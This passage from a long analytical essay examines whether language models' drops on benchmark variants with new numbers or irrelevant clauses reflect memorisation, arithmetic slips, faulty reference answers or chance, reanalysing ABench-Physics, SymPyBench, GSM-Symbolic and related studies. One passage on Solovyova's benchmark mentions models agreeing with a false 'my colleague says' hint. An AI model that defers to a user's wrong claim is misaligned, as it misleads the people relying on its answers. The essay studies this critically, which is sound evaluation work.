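The static problems are also rewritten versions of textbook problems. DeepSeek R1 changed their scenarios, and human reviewers then corrected and paraphrased them. The benchmark therefore compares rewritten problems with versions of them that have new numbers, so it doesn't measure any drop in score caused by the rewriting itself. The paper describes changes to the setting and wording at that stage but none to the values, so a memorized answer could still have helped on the static version. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often models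 gave the old answer to a new variant, which would show whether memorized answers helped.

### Faulty answers and the reinforcement-learning claim

An error in the test itself could also cause a drop. Under the all-variants rule, one wrong reference answer makes every model fail the whole problem. If one in ten variants had a wrong reference answer, and these were spread at random, 27% of the three-variant templates would contain at least one (1 − 0.9³).

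The scores may reflect such a ceiling. The eleven models with static scores of 70% or more all have dynamic scores between 48% and 55%, but on the benchmark's separate set of 400 fixed, harder problems, they range from 12.5% for QwQ-32B to 43% for Gemini. Models that differ this much in ability would probably differ more on the variants too, unless some variants were impossible to get right. The same pattern could arise if most of the templates were either very easy or very hard, so it is a reason to check the answers but doesn't show that they are wrong.

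Audits of other physics benchmarks make the suspicion more plausible. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine questions on which graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model. In three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, the physicists blamed the model in only 4 of 152 cases. They traced the rest to faulty questions, wrong reference answers or graders that failed to recognize a correct answer. On a sample of 100 problems from PHYBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 36.9% in 2025, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 26.5% to 90.2% after the researchers excluded 13 problems and replaced the grader. Most of the PHYBench errors came from a grader that mishandled formulas, a problem that ABench-Physics avoids by asking only for numbers. But Ansari and colleagues also found faulty questions and answers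 in all three collections, even though none of them generated new answers automatically.

Zhang and colleagues also argue from their table that reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and receives rewards for good results, prepares it better for new numbers than training on worked examples does. This is hard to reconcile with the result for o3, which was trained extensively with reinforcement learning and has the largest drop in the table, 28 points. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, shares the smallest drop, 19 points.

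Their claim is about relative losses, which support it slightly better, since o1 and o3-mini lose only 27% of their static scores. But o3 loses 35%. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1, which the company built from the same base model largely through reinforcement learning. V3 falls from 70 to 50 and R1 from 77 to 55, so each loses two sevenths of its static score. Arithmetic alone also makes relative losses smaller for strong models. At the lower limit of p³, a model with a static score of 79% would lose 38% of it and a model with 49% would lose 76%, even if new numbers affected neither model.

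### Asking the same question again

Chance could produce such a drop only if models often gave different answers to the same question, and current models do. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a medical test, measures this with pass^k, the share of cases that a system answers correctly on all k attempts. Pass^k is like an all-variants score, except that the question stays the same on every attempt.

Two tests outside physics show how far such a score can fall below the average. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), models have to fix real software problems and prove the fix correct. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 succeeded on an average of 49.6% of the tasks over four runs, but on only 24% in all four. The tasks didn't change between runs, yet this gap of about 26 points is slightly larger than the average drop on ABench-Physics. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), GPT-5.1 answered 200 multiple-choice questions that involve a geochemistry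 simulator. Over four runs, it got 59% of the questions right at least once and wrong at least once. Both tasks are longer and messier than a textbook exercise, and a model is probably more consistent on a ramp problem. These results show only that a drop this large can occur without changing the numbers.

A stable average can hide changes in individual answers, because answers that change from right to wrong cancel those that change from wrong to right. Imani and colleagues ran three Llama models five times each on their benchmark and called the results stable. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy, for example, stayed between 63.6% and 64.7%. In *SWE-Proof*, the average was about as steady across runs, although half the tasks had different outcomes in different runs.

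Researchers often try to remove randomness by setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next piece of text at every step. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, found that this doesn't work reliably. They ran each configuration 30 times on six sets of tasks, including SciBench, a collection of college-level science problems. Where they varied the temperature, scores at zero spread about as widely as scores at 0.7, and sometimes more. Across the 12 models they compared, differences between whole runs explained only 0.6% of the variation in results on individual questions, but 26.7% remained after accounting for the model, task, question and run. If a model attempts each version of a problem only once, this remaining variation can't be separated from the effect of changing the numbers.

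Chance isn't always the main explanation. In *DynaMath*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2024) turned 501 mathematics questions with pictures into programs and generated ten variants of each. GPT-4o averaged 63.7% but solved all ten variants of only 34.7% of the questions. The researchers also repeated unchanged questions five times, and on average 94.1% of GPT-4o's answers agreed with its first one, so random slips can account for only part of the gap. On 21.8% of the questions, GPT-4o solved some variants on every repetition and failed others on every repetition.

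One of these questions shows the graph of f(x) = |x − a| and asks whether the function is differentiable at x = 0. It is, unless a = 0, because the graph's only sharp corner is at x = a. In seven of eight further variants with a shifted corner, GPT-4o still placed the corner at 0, where nearly every textbook draws it. GPT-4o seems to have relied on a remembered pattern instead of the question, although misreading the image would have the same effect. Misreading was the most common type of error that Zou and colleagues found for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

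Claude made a similar mistake. It usually still answered 2π when the period of a sine curve changed from 2π to π or 4π. Such unchanged answers made up only 4.1% of the errors examined, even in a test where the new values clearly mattered.

### How few problems SymPyBench compares

SymPyBench reports accuracy on single instances, so it avoids the main weakness of ABench-Physics. Its exact-match accuracy is the share of instances in which a model gets every part right. Its consistency score is the share of problem groups in which the model solves every variant. GPT-4 Turbo scored 53.7% on exact-match accuracy and 33.3% on consistency, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 65.5% and 42.4%.

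The gap between the two measures is little evidence of how changing the numbers affects accuracy, because each group also mixes new wordings and, for single-part problems, three answer formats. Accuracy differed a great deal between formats, so a model could fail a group even if the new values caused it no trouble. There is also no score on the original exercises for comparison.

Despite the 15,045 instances, the consistency scores also seem to rest on very few groups. Imani and colleagues don't give the number, but their percentages allow a reconstruction. For each model they report the share of groups with every variant right, with every variant wrong, and with about half of them right. For Claude these are 42.42%, 18.18% and 6.06%. The smallest number of groups that can produce all three is 33, with counts of 14, 6 and 2. Multiples of 33 would fit too, but only if all the counts happened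 to be multiples as well. The other models give similarly small numbers:

| Model | Exact-match accuracy | Consistency score | Inferred number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.5% | 42.4% | 14 of 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.5% | 34.4% | 11 of 32 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.2% | 34.9% | 22 of 63 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.7% | 37.7% | 20 of 53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.2% | 28.3% | 15 of 53 |
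| GPT-4 Turbo | 53.7% | 33.3% | 11 of 33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50.2% | 20.6% | 13 of 63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.5% | 17.5% | 11 of 63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4% | 5.7% | 3 of 53 |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the uncertainty of such a share. For a share s of n independent groups, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For Claude's 14 of 33:

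√(0.424 × 0.576/33) = 0.086, so the interval is 0.424 ± 0.169, or 26% to 59%

Five of the other eight models score inside that interval. Imani and colleagues single out Claude for its consistency, but its lead over GPT-4 Turbo is three groups. The different totals also suggest that not all models were tested on the same groups, which makes close comparisons even less reliable. The data do support the broader finding that Qwen2.5-7B, with 3 of 53 groups, is less consistent than the large models.

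The reconstructed counts also show that Claude's errors were concentrated in particular problems. Each group contains at least the three wordings of its template, so if the errors had been spread evenly and independently, Claude would have solved every variant in at most 28% of the groups (0.655³). It solved every variant in 42% and failed every variant in 18%. This pattern would be expected if success depended largely on whether the model could handle the underlying problem, and less on which version it received. Still, 13 of the 33 groups had mixed results, and the published figures don't show whether values, wording, format or chance caused them.

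### Measuring the effect of the numbers alone

A better test would first report accuracy per variant, which can be compared fairly with accuracy on the original problem. It would also run the original as many times as there are variants. If a model solves 55% of the original problems in all three repeated runs and solves all three variants for 53% of problems, the new numbers have almost no effect. If the second figure is 30%, they matter. Neither physics benchmark reports this comparison, though both could add it without writing new problems.

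The confidence intervals have to take account of the templates. Three variants of a ramp problem are not three independent pieces of evidence, because a model that doesn't know how to treat the ramp will fail all of them. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations within each group to the ordinary formula:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

Here n is the number of answers, s̄ is their average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different answers i and j from the same template. In data from Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on a reading test with many questions per passage. It was nearly twice the ordinary one on a mathematics test that gives the same 250 problems in several languages, which is much like a set of templates with ten variants each.

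The model described earlier for ABench-Physics always solves 44 problems and has a 55% chance on the rest. If its answers to the 300 variants are treated as independent, the interval extends 4.9 points on either side of its average. Clustering the answers by template widens this to 6.1 points. If the model always got all three variants of a problem right or all three wrong, the interval would extend 8.5 points on either side, the same as for 100 single questions.

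The quantity of interest is the difference between variants and originals, and it is best to calculate it template by template, so that a problem's general difficulty cancels out. With T templates, K runs of each original and M variants of each, and assuming that new numbers have no effect, the standard error of the average difference is

√(average of q(1 − q) × (1/K + 1/M)/T)

For the same model, one run of each original and three variants gives an interval of 8.4 points on either side, so a true loss of five points would be easy to miss. Using ten runs and ten variants of the same 100 templates reduces the interval to 3.3 points. A program can generate the additional variants with little effort, but testing whether the result holds for physics problems in general requires new templates.

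Some newer work comes closer to this design. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) used different random seeds to generate five versions of a 405-problem arithmetic test with altered rules. When GPT-5 had to infer the rules from 512 examples, it averaged 87.2% across the five versions, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.7 points if the problems were independent, so changing the problems had no detectable effect on the average score. In symbolic mathematics, *ASyMOB* applied numerical and other changes to a much larger set of problems. Most models did far worse after minor changes, but the strongest systems were much more robust, so results for GPT-4o may not hold for its successors.

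Neither physics benchmark has published results for models released after the first half of 2025. Ant Ling's *ABench* (2025), the developers' own page, lists the 100 templates as released but gives no scores for newer models. The closest figure for a later model is from *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026), which tested GPT-5.2 on 12 physics tasks, each with 50 fresh sets of values from physically plausible ranges. GPT-5.2 answered 85.0% correctly, with a confidence interval of about 82% to 88% if the 600 answers are treated as independent. If it always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others, there would be only 12 independent observations, and the interval would be 65% to 100%. The study shows that GPT-5.2 could usually apply known laws to values it had not seen, but it has no original versions to compare with, so it does not measure whether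 accuracy falls when the numbers change.

Models are also increasingly likely to have been trained on this kind of test. The training dataset *TIRE* consists of 19,144 worked problems that its pipeline generated from 3,051 formulas, with about six sets of values per formula, and training of this kind directly rewards solution-pattern retrieval. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained three small models on it, and these scored 2.4 to 5.6 points higher on SciBench's physics problems than the same models trained on an equal amount of data from the best competing dataset. Some of the formulas came from SciBench, but on three benchmarks that had supplied none, the average advantage over the strongest competitor was still 1.7 to 3.3 points.

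## Wrong physics or wrong arithmetic

Most benchmarks mark only the final answer, so a lower score on variants may come from the new calculations and have nothing to do with physics. For the ramp with h = 3.2 m, where the correct speed is 7.92 m/s, three wrong answers have three different causes:

| Answer | How a model could arrive at it | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| 9.90 m/s | It repeats the answer for a height of 5 m | Recalled answer |
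| 6.69 m/s | It uses √(10gh/7), the formula for a rolling sphere | Wrong law |
| 7.26 m/s | It uses √(2gh) but drops a carry, and takes the root of 52.72 instead of 62.72 | Slip in calculation |

A calculator would correct only the 7.26 m/s answer. Other answers, such as 5.60 m/s, are harder to classify. That value equals √(gh), and a model can get it through a physics error, by leaving the ½ out of the kinetic energy, or through an arithmetic error, by forgetting to double 31.36 before taking the square root. A grader has to read the working to tell which happened.

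### Why language models miscalculate

One way to multiply 19.6 by 3.2 on paper is to add 58.8 and 3.92. The ones column comes to more than ten, and the carry turns the leading 5 into a 6. A language model that writes down 62.72 directly has to produce the 6 before it has written any of the digits that determine the carry. If it writes out 58.8 and 3.92 first, it can refer back to them when it adds, which is one reason longer working makes models more accurate.

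The way models read numbers adds another difficulty. Software first cuts the text into tokens, pieces that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it cuts long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, show what this does to a sum, and how commas change it:

| | Tokens without commas | Tokens with commas |
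|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 / 208 / 0 | 8 / 302 / 080 |
| Second number | 352 / 945 / 6 | 3 / 529 / 456 |
| Sum | 118 / 315 / 36 | 11 / 831 / 536 |

Without commas, the middle group of digits counts tens in the two numbers but hundreds in the sum, so the groups don't line up. On sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, adding commas raised the accuracy of the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 from 75.6% to 97.8%, and that of GPT-4 from 84.4% to 98.9%. Separators such as # worked about as well, so the gain can't be explained by commas looking familiar. When the sum had more digits than either number and there were no separators, GPT-3.5 was right only 8% of the time. Almost all its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong.

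Numbers in introductory physics are usually shorter than this, and some models, such as Llama 2, read every digit as a separate token. Misaligned groups of digits therefore probably explain few failures on ramp problems, but carrying remains difficult however the digits are split. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested newer models on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits without writing out any working. Carry errors and misaligned digits accounted for 87.9% of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

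Multiplication is harder because most digits of a product depend on several digits of both factors. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that models have the most trouble with a product's middle digits. In a physics problem that accepts errors of up to 1%, some of those mistakes would not make the answer wrong.

Memory can also affect the arithmetic. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) tested multiplication in Qwen2.5, a family of open models. The small versions were clearly more accurate on products that appear in a reference corpus. The larger versions made fewer errors, and a larger share of those were off by an exact multiple of 10, up to 100, as when a person slips in long multiplication. A small model may therefore do worse when a ramp's height changes because it has rarely seen the multiplication the new height requires, even if it never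 memorized the ramp problem.

### GPT-3.5's arithmetic and its exam marks

In *The impact of AI in physics education*, Yeadon and Hardy (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on 1,337 exam and textbook questions. It scored 83.4% on GCSE questions (for British pupils aged about 16), 63.8% on A-level questions (for 18-year-olds) and 37.4% on introductory university questions. In a separate test of 5,000 arithmetic operations, it got 45.2% right. Half of these operations combined two whole numbers of one to five digits, and the other half applied a function such as a square, logarithm or sine to a single number.

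The 45.2% understates how useful GPT-3.5 was for physics, because the preprint of *The Impact of AI in Physics Education* (Yeadon and Hardy, 2023) counted an answer as correct only if it was right to five decimal places. Allowing an error of up to 5% raises the share of correct answers to 75.8% for operations on two numbers and 63.2% for operations on one, or about 70% overall. GPT-3.5 added and subtracted well at every number length, but its multiplication and division got worse as the numbers grew.

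The two tests used different questions, so they can't show how many exam marks GPT-3.5 lost through arithmetic. Over 99% of the university questions were numerical, so arithmetic errors could have had a large effect there. On the GCSE papers, however, GPT-3.5 did better on numerical questions than on multiple-choice or written ones. That would be surprising if arithmetic were its main weakness, although GCSE papers use simpler numbers. Kortemeyer estimated that reliable arithmetic would have added only about five points to ChatGPT's course total, which also suggests a modest effect.

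### Choosing a formula or a number

A more direct way to separate physics from arithmetic is to remove the calculation. In SymPyBench, the benchmark of generated university exercises, Imani and colleagues gave some problems in three formats. The free-form version asks for a number with its unit. The other two offer four options, which are numbers in one version and formulas in the other. This table shows the share of answers that were entirely correct for three of Meta's models:

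| Model | Free-form | Numerical options | Formula options | Formula options, on problems missed with numerical options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 57.7% | 65.2% | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) | 44.4% | 47.6% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 25.0% | 59.4% | 57.2% | 60.9% |

Imani and colleagues conclude that the two Llama 4 models mostly understand the physics and lose marks through arithmetic and unit conversion. They checked 100 examples by hand and found mainly these errors. Llama 3.1 405B did no better with formulas than with numbers, and the researchers attribute many of its errors to gaps in understanding. The free-form scores are hard to compare with the others because free-form questions average two or three linked parts, and the model must get every part right.

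The obvious objection, which Imani and colleagues raise themselves, is that options give hints. One of their examples is about a fan that speeds up from rest and then brakes. The options for the angular acceleration and the stopping time are:

A: ω/Δt and −ω/α_brake
B: ω/Δt and ω/α_brake
C: 2ω/Δt and −ω/α_brake
D: ω/Δt and −ω/(2α_brake)

Option A is correct, and each wrong option differs from it in one way, so a solver can find A without reading the question by taking the most common expression for each part. This shortcut can't explain the gap between formats, because Imani and colleagues made the numerical options by putting values into the formulas, and the most common numbers therefore also lead to A.

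Formulas give an extra hint because they show which quantities matter and how to combine them. A model that would not produce the step of dividing ω by Δt on its own may still recognize the expression when given it. Part of Maverick's 30-point gap could therefore arise because recognizing a formula is easier than producing one.

Another part comes from units. An earlier version of the fan problem gives the speed as 320 revolutions per minute and asks for an acceleration in rad/s². The formula ω/Δt is correct whatever the units, so a model can choose it without converting them. When the options are numerical, the model has to multiply by 2π/60. Recognizing the need to convert is part of the physics, even if the conversion itself is arithmetic.

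The table's last column shows that Maverick chose the right formula on 95.0% of the problems it had missed in numerical form, almost the same as its 95.7% on all formula questions. If misunderstood physics had caused many of its numerical errors, it should have done worse on the formulas for those problems. The result therefore supports Imani and colleagues' interpretation of Maverick's errors, unless the hints made the formulas easy even for problems it didn't understand.

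By the same reasoning, their interpretation of Llama 3.1 405B's results is weaker. The model chose the right formula slightly more often on problems it had missed in numerical form (60.9%) than on formula questions in general (57.2%). If it had gaps in its knowledge of particular topics, it should have done worse on the problems it had missed. Over the whole benchmark, it also scored 20 points lower than Llama 3.3 70B, a much smaller model that Meta released a few months later. A problem with how it ran or how it formatted its answers could explain both results.

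### New numbers in school arithmetic

The same question arises for arithmetic word problems, where researchers have tested changed numbers more often than in physics. GSM-Symbolic takes 100 problems from GSM8K, a well-known set of school exercises, and creates 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. It interprets models' lower scores on the variants as evidence that they lack genuine reasoning.

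*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the original models. All were open models from 2024 or earlier with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Only eight showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. The variants also contained larger numbers than the original problems, and once the researchers adjusted for this, the change remained significant for only four models.

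Długosz and colleagues then asked the eight models to write a short Python function, which a computer ran to get the answer. Larger numbers no longer had a significant effect on accuracy. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the drop on the variants also disappeared, so its trouble seems to have been arithmetic. By contrast, larger numbers had little or no effect on Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, whose scores fell only with the original wording of the instructions and worked examples. The best explanation the researchers could find for these two models was patterns learned in training.

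A drop can also look larger than it is when the baseline includes only problems the model has already solved. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) started with 1,885 GSM8K problems that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B had solved, then changed the numbers. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. In the variant, she sells 30 in April and a fifth as many in May, for a total of 36. The researchers kept 732 variants that passed their checks. GPT-OSS solved 87.8% of them, the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 solved 80.6%, and Google's Gemma4 31B solved 74.2%.

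Barker and colleagues report these as drops of 12 percentage points for GPT-OSS, 19 for DeepSeek R1 and 26 for Gemma4, measured from a starting score of 100%. But only GPT-OSS had solved all the originals. DeepSeek R1 had solved 1,659 of the full set of 2,000 problems and Gemma4 had solved 1,627, so they can't have solved more than 88.0% and 86.3% of the 1,885. If the 732 problems were typical of the 1,885, DeepSeek R1 lost at most about 7 points and Gemma4 at most about 12. Some of GPT-OSS's 12-point drop would probably also have appeared in a second run of the unchanged problems, because the researchers selected problems it had solved in a single run.

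Even so, GPT-OSS missed about one in eight variants of GSM8K problems it had just solved, though the variants had small numbers and the same steps. On two sets of shorter, more regular problems, it solved 98.8% and 100% of the variants. Weak arithmetic alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since changing the numbers affects the calculation in all three sets. Barker and colleagues suggest that GSM8K's longer and more varied wording leaves more room for reasoning errors. They also warn that some failures may come from answers that were cut off or hard for the software to read.

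Models can also get a problem wrong because of the way a number is written. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, changed expressions such as "$5" to "5 dollars" and "60%" to "60 percent" in 336 GSM8K problems. The calculation stayed the same, but many answers went from right to wrong: 63.1% for Mistral-7B, 43.8% for Llama-3-8B and 39.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Changing the characters' names in other problems had about half as much effect. Han and colleagues don't count answers that went from wrong to right, so overall accuracy may have fallen by less. The three models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so we can't use these rates to predict how a large current model would handle a ramp described as "3.2 metres" high rather than "3.2 m".

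### GPT-4 with a calculator

If arithmetic were the main obstacle, a calculator should remove most errors. Davis and Aaronson (2025), in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, report an early trial of this idea from June to August 2023. They connected GPT-4 either to Wolfram Alpha, a service that solves mathematical problems and looks up data, or to Code Interpreter, which let GPT-4 write and run Python programs. They wrote 105 new problems for the test, in three sets:

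| Problem set | Problems | Score with Wolfram Alpha | Score with Code Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary numerical | 32 | 8.25 (26%) | 10 (31%) |
| Calculation-free | 53 | 30.7 (58%) | 34.2 (65%) |
| Motivated numerical | 20 | 14.3 (72%) | 13.8 (69%) |

Davis wrote the "arbitrary" problems, which mostly combine elementary science with tedious geometry or algebra. One is to find the gravitational force between a gold shell and a copper shell. The "calculation-free" problems need only general knowledge and some spatial reasoning, and random guessing on them would earn 22.6 points. Aaronson wrote the "motivated" problems, which someone might ask out of curiosity, such as how much time a plane would save by flying from New York to Tel Aviv through a straight tunnel.

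The arbitrary set is the closest to a physics exam, and GPT-4 did worst on it despite having a calculator. With Wolfram Alpha, it got no credit for 23 of the 32 problems. Davis and Aaronson attributed 16 of these failures to misunderstanding the problem or setting up the analysis incorrectly, and three more to using a wrong formula. They also found that both systems did best on problems that a single formula can solve, where retrieving a solution pattern works best.

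Other failures came from the exchange between GPT-4 and the tool:

- **Asking for nothing useful.** GPT-4 once sent Wolfram Alpha the input "F = m*a; F" and got back "a m".
- **Failing to use a correct result.** Wolfram Alpha returned one correct answer in metres, but the problem asked for astronomical units. GPT-4 made eight calls without managing to convert it. In another case, the answer came back as a fraction with more than 1,500 digits above and below the line, and GPT-4 didn't ask for a decimal.
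- **Not using the tool.** In a compound-interest problem, the version with Code Interpreter tried to work through the years without running any code, and got the answer wrong.

GPT-4 failed one problem because it didn't recognize the correct answer when Wolfram Alpha returned it. The problem describes photons whose energies cluster around 2 eV, with a small probability of any positive energy, and asks for the average wavelength. Wavelength is hc/E, which grows without limit as E approaches zero, so the average is infinite. *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins*, Aaronson's blog post about the trial, describes how GPT-4 set up the integral correctly and sent it to Wolfram Alpha. When the result diverged, GPT-4 apologized for its mistake and tried again, several times.

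Davis and Aaronson are confident that the tools helped, but they ran only a few tests of GPT-4 without them, so the trial doesn't measure how much. They note that the SciBench team, which tested GPT-4 in the same period using its own instructions instead of OpenAI's plug-ins, found that Wolfram lowered GPT-4's scores. In 2023, how much such tools helped depended heavily on how well the model could use them.

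### What code execution and reasoning models have changed

Reasoning improved models' arithmetic even without tools. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Nearly all were excellent at addition. Models that reasoned at length were much better at multiplication and division than those that did little or no reasoning, which did badly, but they could use 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

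This test is much stricter than a physics exam. Its main score is roughly the share of the 15 digits that a model gets right before its first error, so an answer with three correct digits scores only 20%, even though three digits are enough for most textbook problems. A model can therefore score poorly on this test and still calculate the speed on the ramp accurately enough.

Results on textbook problems suggest that arithmetic was no longer a major obstacle by early 2025. o3-mini attempted each of Bralin and Rebello's text-only exercises five times and made an error of any kind on only 6% of them. In 2023, calculation errors alone had affected about half of ChatGPT's numerical homework.

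Running code removes arithmetic slips instead of just making them rarer. In *AI-rithmetic*, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only system whose accuracy didn't fall well below 100% as the numbers got longer. *Close enough?* (2026) notes that commercial models have become better at arithmetic and often use tools for larger calculations. Długosz and colleagues caution that in earlier work on GSM8K, larger numbers often made the models' reasoning worse too, which a calculator can't correct.

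For tests that change the numbers, it therefore matters whether the model could run code, which isn't always clear. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators but couldn't verify that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 complied, because the companies don't show everything the models do before answering. If a model does run code, a drop in its score on the variants is better evidence of a problem with the physics.

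## Adding irrelevant information

Adding a distractor doesn't change the calculation a problem requires. If a model solves a problem but fails it after an irrelevant sentence is added, weak arithmetic is therefore an unlikely cause. This makes distractors seem like a cleaner test of reasoning than new numbers, provided the added information is irrelevant, and most of the disagreement about these tests is over whether it is.

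### Irrelevance depends on the situation

In physics, a solver often can't tell whether a quantity matters without doing some of the physics. The mass of the block on the frictionless ramp cancels because every term of the energy equation contains it. It would also cancel on a rough ramp, where friction is proportional to the block's weight. With air resistance it would not, because drag depends on the block's size, shape and speed but not on its mass. If the drag force is kv², the speed after sliding a distance s down a slope of angle θ is

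v = √((mg sin θ/k) × (1 − e^(−2ks/m)))

For a box with a frontal area of 0.1 m², the drag constant k is about 0.06 kg/m. On a 30° ramp 5 m high and 10 m long, a 1 kg box would reach 7.55 m/s and a 10 kg box 9.61 m/s. Without air resistance, both would reach 9.90 m/s, so the mass is a distractor in that problem but necessary when drag is included.

The table shows three sentences that one could add to the original problem, in which the block starts from rest 5 m up a frictionless ramp.

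| Added sentence | Correct speed at the bottom | Speed if the solver uses the added number |
|---|---|---|
| The student who releases the block is 19 years old. | 9.90 m/s | No obvious way to use it |
| The floor beyond the ramp has a friction coefficient of 0.3. | 9.90 m/s | 8.28 m/s |
| The ramp stands on a platform 1 m high. | 9.90 m/s or 8.85 m/s | 8.85 m/s |

A solver can ignore the student's age without knowing any physics. The friction coefficient is a better test, because problems that give one usually require it and a familiar formula includes it. If the ramp were rough and inclined at 45°, the speed would be √(2gh(1 − μ)), or 8.28 m/s. To reject the coefficient, the solver has to notice that the required speed is the block's speed before it touches the floor. If the problem were to find how far the block slides across the floor, the solver would need the coefficient, and the answer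 would be h/μ, or 16.7 m.

The platform makes the problem ambiguous. If the 5 m is measured from the platform, the block drops 5 m and reaches 9.90 m/s, but if it is measured from the ground, the block drops only 4 m and reaches 8.85 m/s. A grader who accepts only 9.90 m/s would mark a defensible reading wrong. People who write distractors usually want irrelevant details, such as the floor's friction coefficient, but they can easily add one that could change the answer, such as the platform.

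### Little evidence from physics

There is little published evidence on distractors in physics problems. ABench-Physics, by Zhang and colleagues, tests new numbers rather than distractors. The next section, on changes of wording, covers a study that puts conflicting cues into inclined-plane problems. The closest thing to a distractor in the studies described so far is the toy truck's bulk in West's 2023 question. GPT-4 wrongly used the bulk to explain why the truck flew further. But West also asked whether the bulk was the reason, so he suggested a wrong answer as well as including an irrelevant fact.

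Solovyova's *Improving LLM Accuracy in Physics* describes a benchmark that systematically adds such suggestions and other traps to questions generated from 28 physical laws. Some questions contain a false hint that begins "My colleague says", and others mix units, such as pascals and atmospheres. Software checks both the number and the unit of each answer. Solovyova reports that models often agreed with the false hints and scored zero on Bernoulli's equation because they confused the units of pressure.

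In Bernoulli's equation, p + ½ρv² + ρgh is constant along a steady flow without friction. For water moving at 3 m/s, the middle term is 4,500 Pa. A solver must convert a pressure of 2 atm to 202,650 Pa before adding it, and entering 2 instead gives a meaningless result. A weak model could plausibly make that error, but a score of exactly zero could also come from a faulty reference answer, like those physicists have found in other benchmarks. Solovyova's article gives no sample sizes, so it is weak evidence of how often either problem occurs.

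The traps also test skills other than ignoring irrelevant information. A pressure given in atmospheres is needed to solve the problem, but the unit is inconvenient. A colleague's wrong answer is a false claim about the solution, and a model that repeats it may be deferring to the user, regardless of what it would have answered without seeing the claim. The main evidence on distractors that are actually irrelevant comes from arithmetic word problems, and one test from 2024 has dominated the discussion.

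### GSM-Symbolic and its NoOp set

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built their variants of GSM8K problems from 100 templates. Each template specified a range for every number, as well as conditions the numbers had to meet, for example that a division must give a whole number. The researchers reviewed ten variants per template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

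They then made harder versions by adding clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that, so an hour costs $31. One added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and another takes 25% off bills above $10. With both, the call costs $18. For the NoOp set, short for "no operation", the researchers instead added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table shows the results for six of the 25 models.

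| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |

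New names alone changed the scores less than new numbers did. Researchers dispute whether the drops in the third column are real, because the original score comes from only 100 questions and is therefore uncertain. For Gemma2-27b-it, the 95% interval extends about 5 points on either side of 92%, so it includes the lower score of 88.3%. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact. In an appendix, they accept that their results would not be statistically significant under the assumptions of ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, which treats both sets of questions as samples. The re-analysis by Długosz and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

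Neither criticism affects the last column. GPT-4o fell by 32 percentage points, far more than sampling error could produce. Extra length can't explain the drop either, because adding two clauses that made the problem longer and harder lowered GPT-4o's score by only 7 points. The NoOp questions also have new names and numbers, so a model could not have passed by repeating a stored answer.

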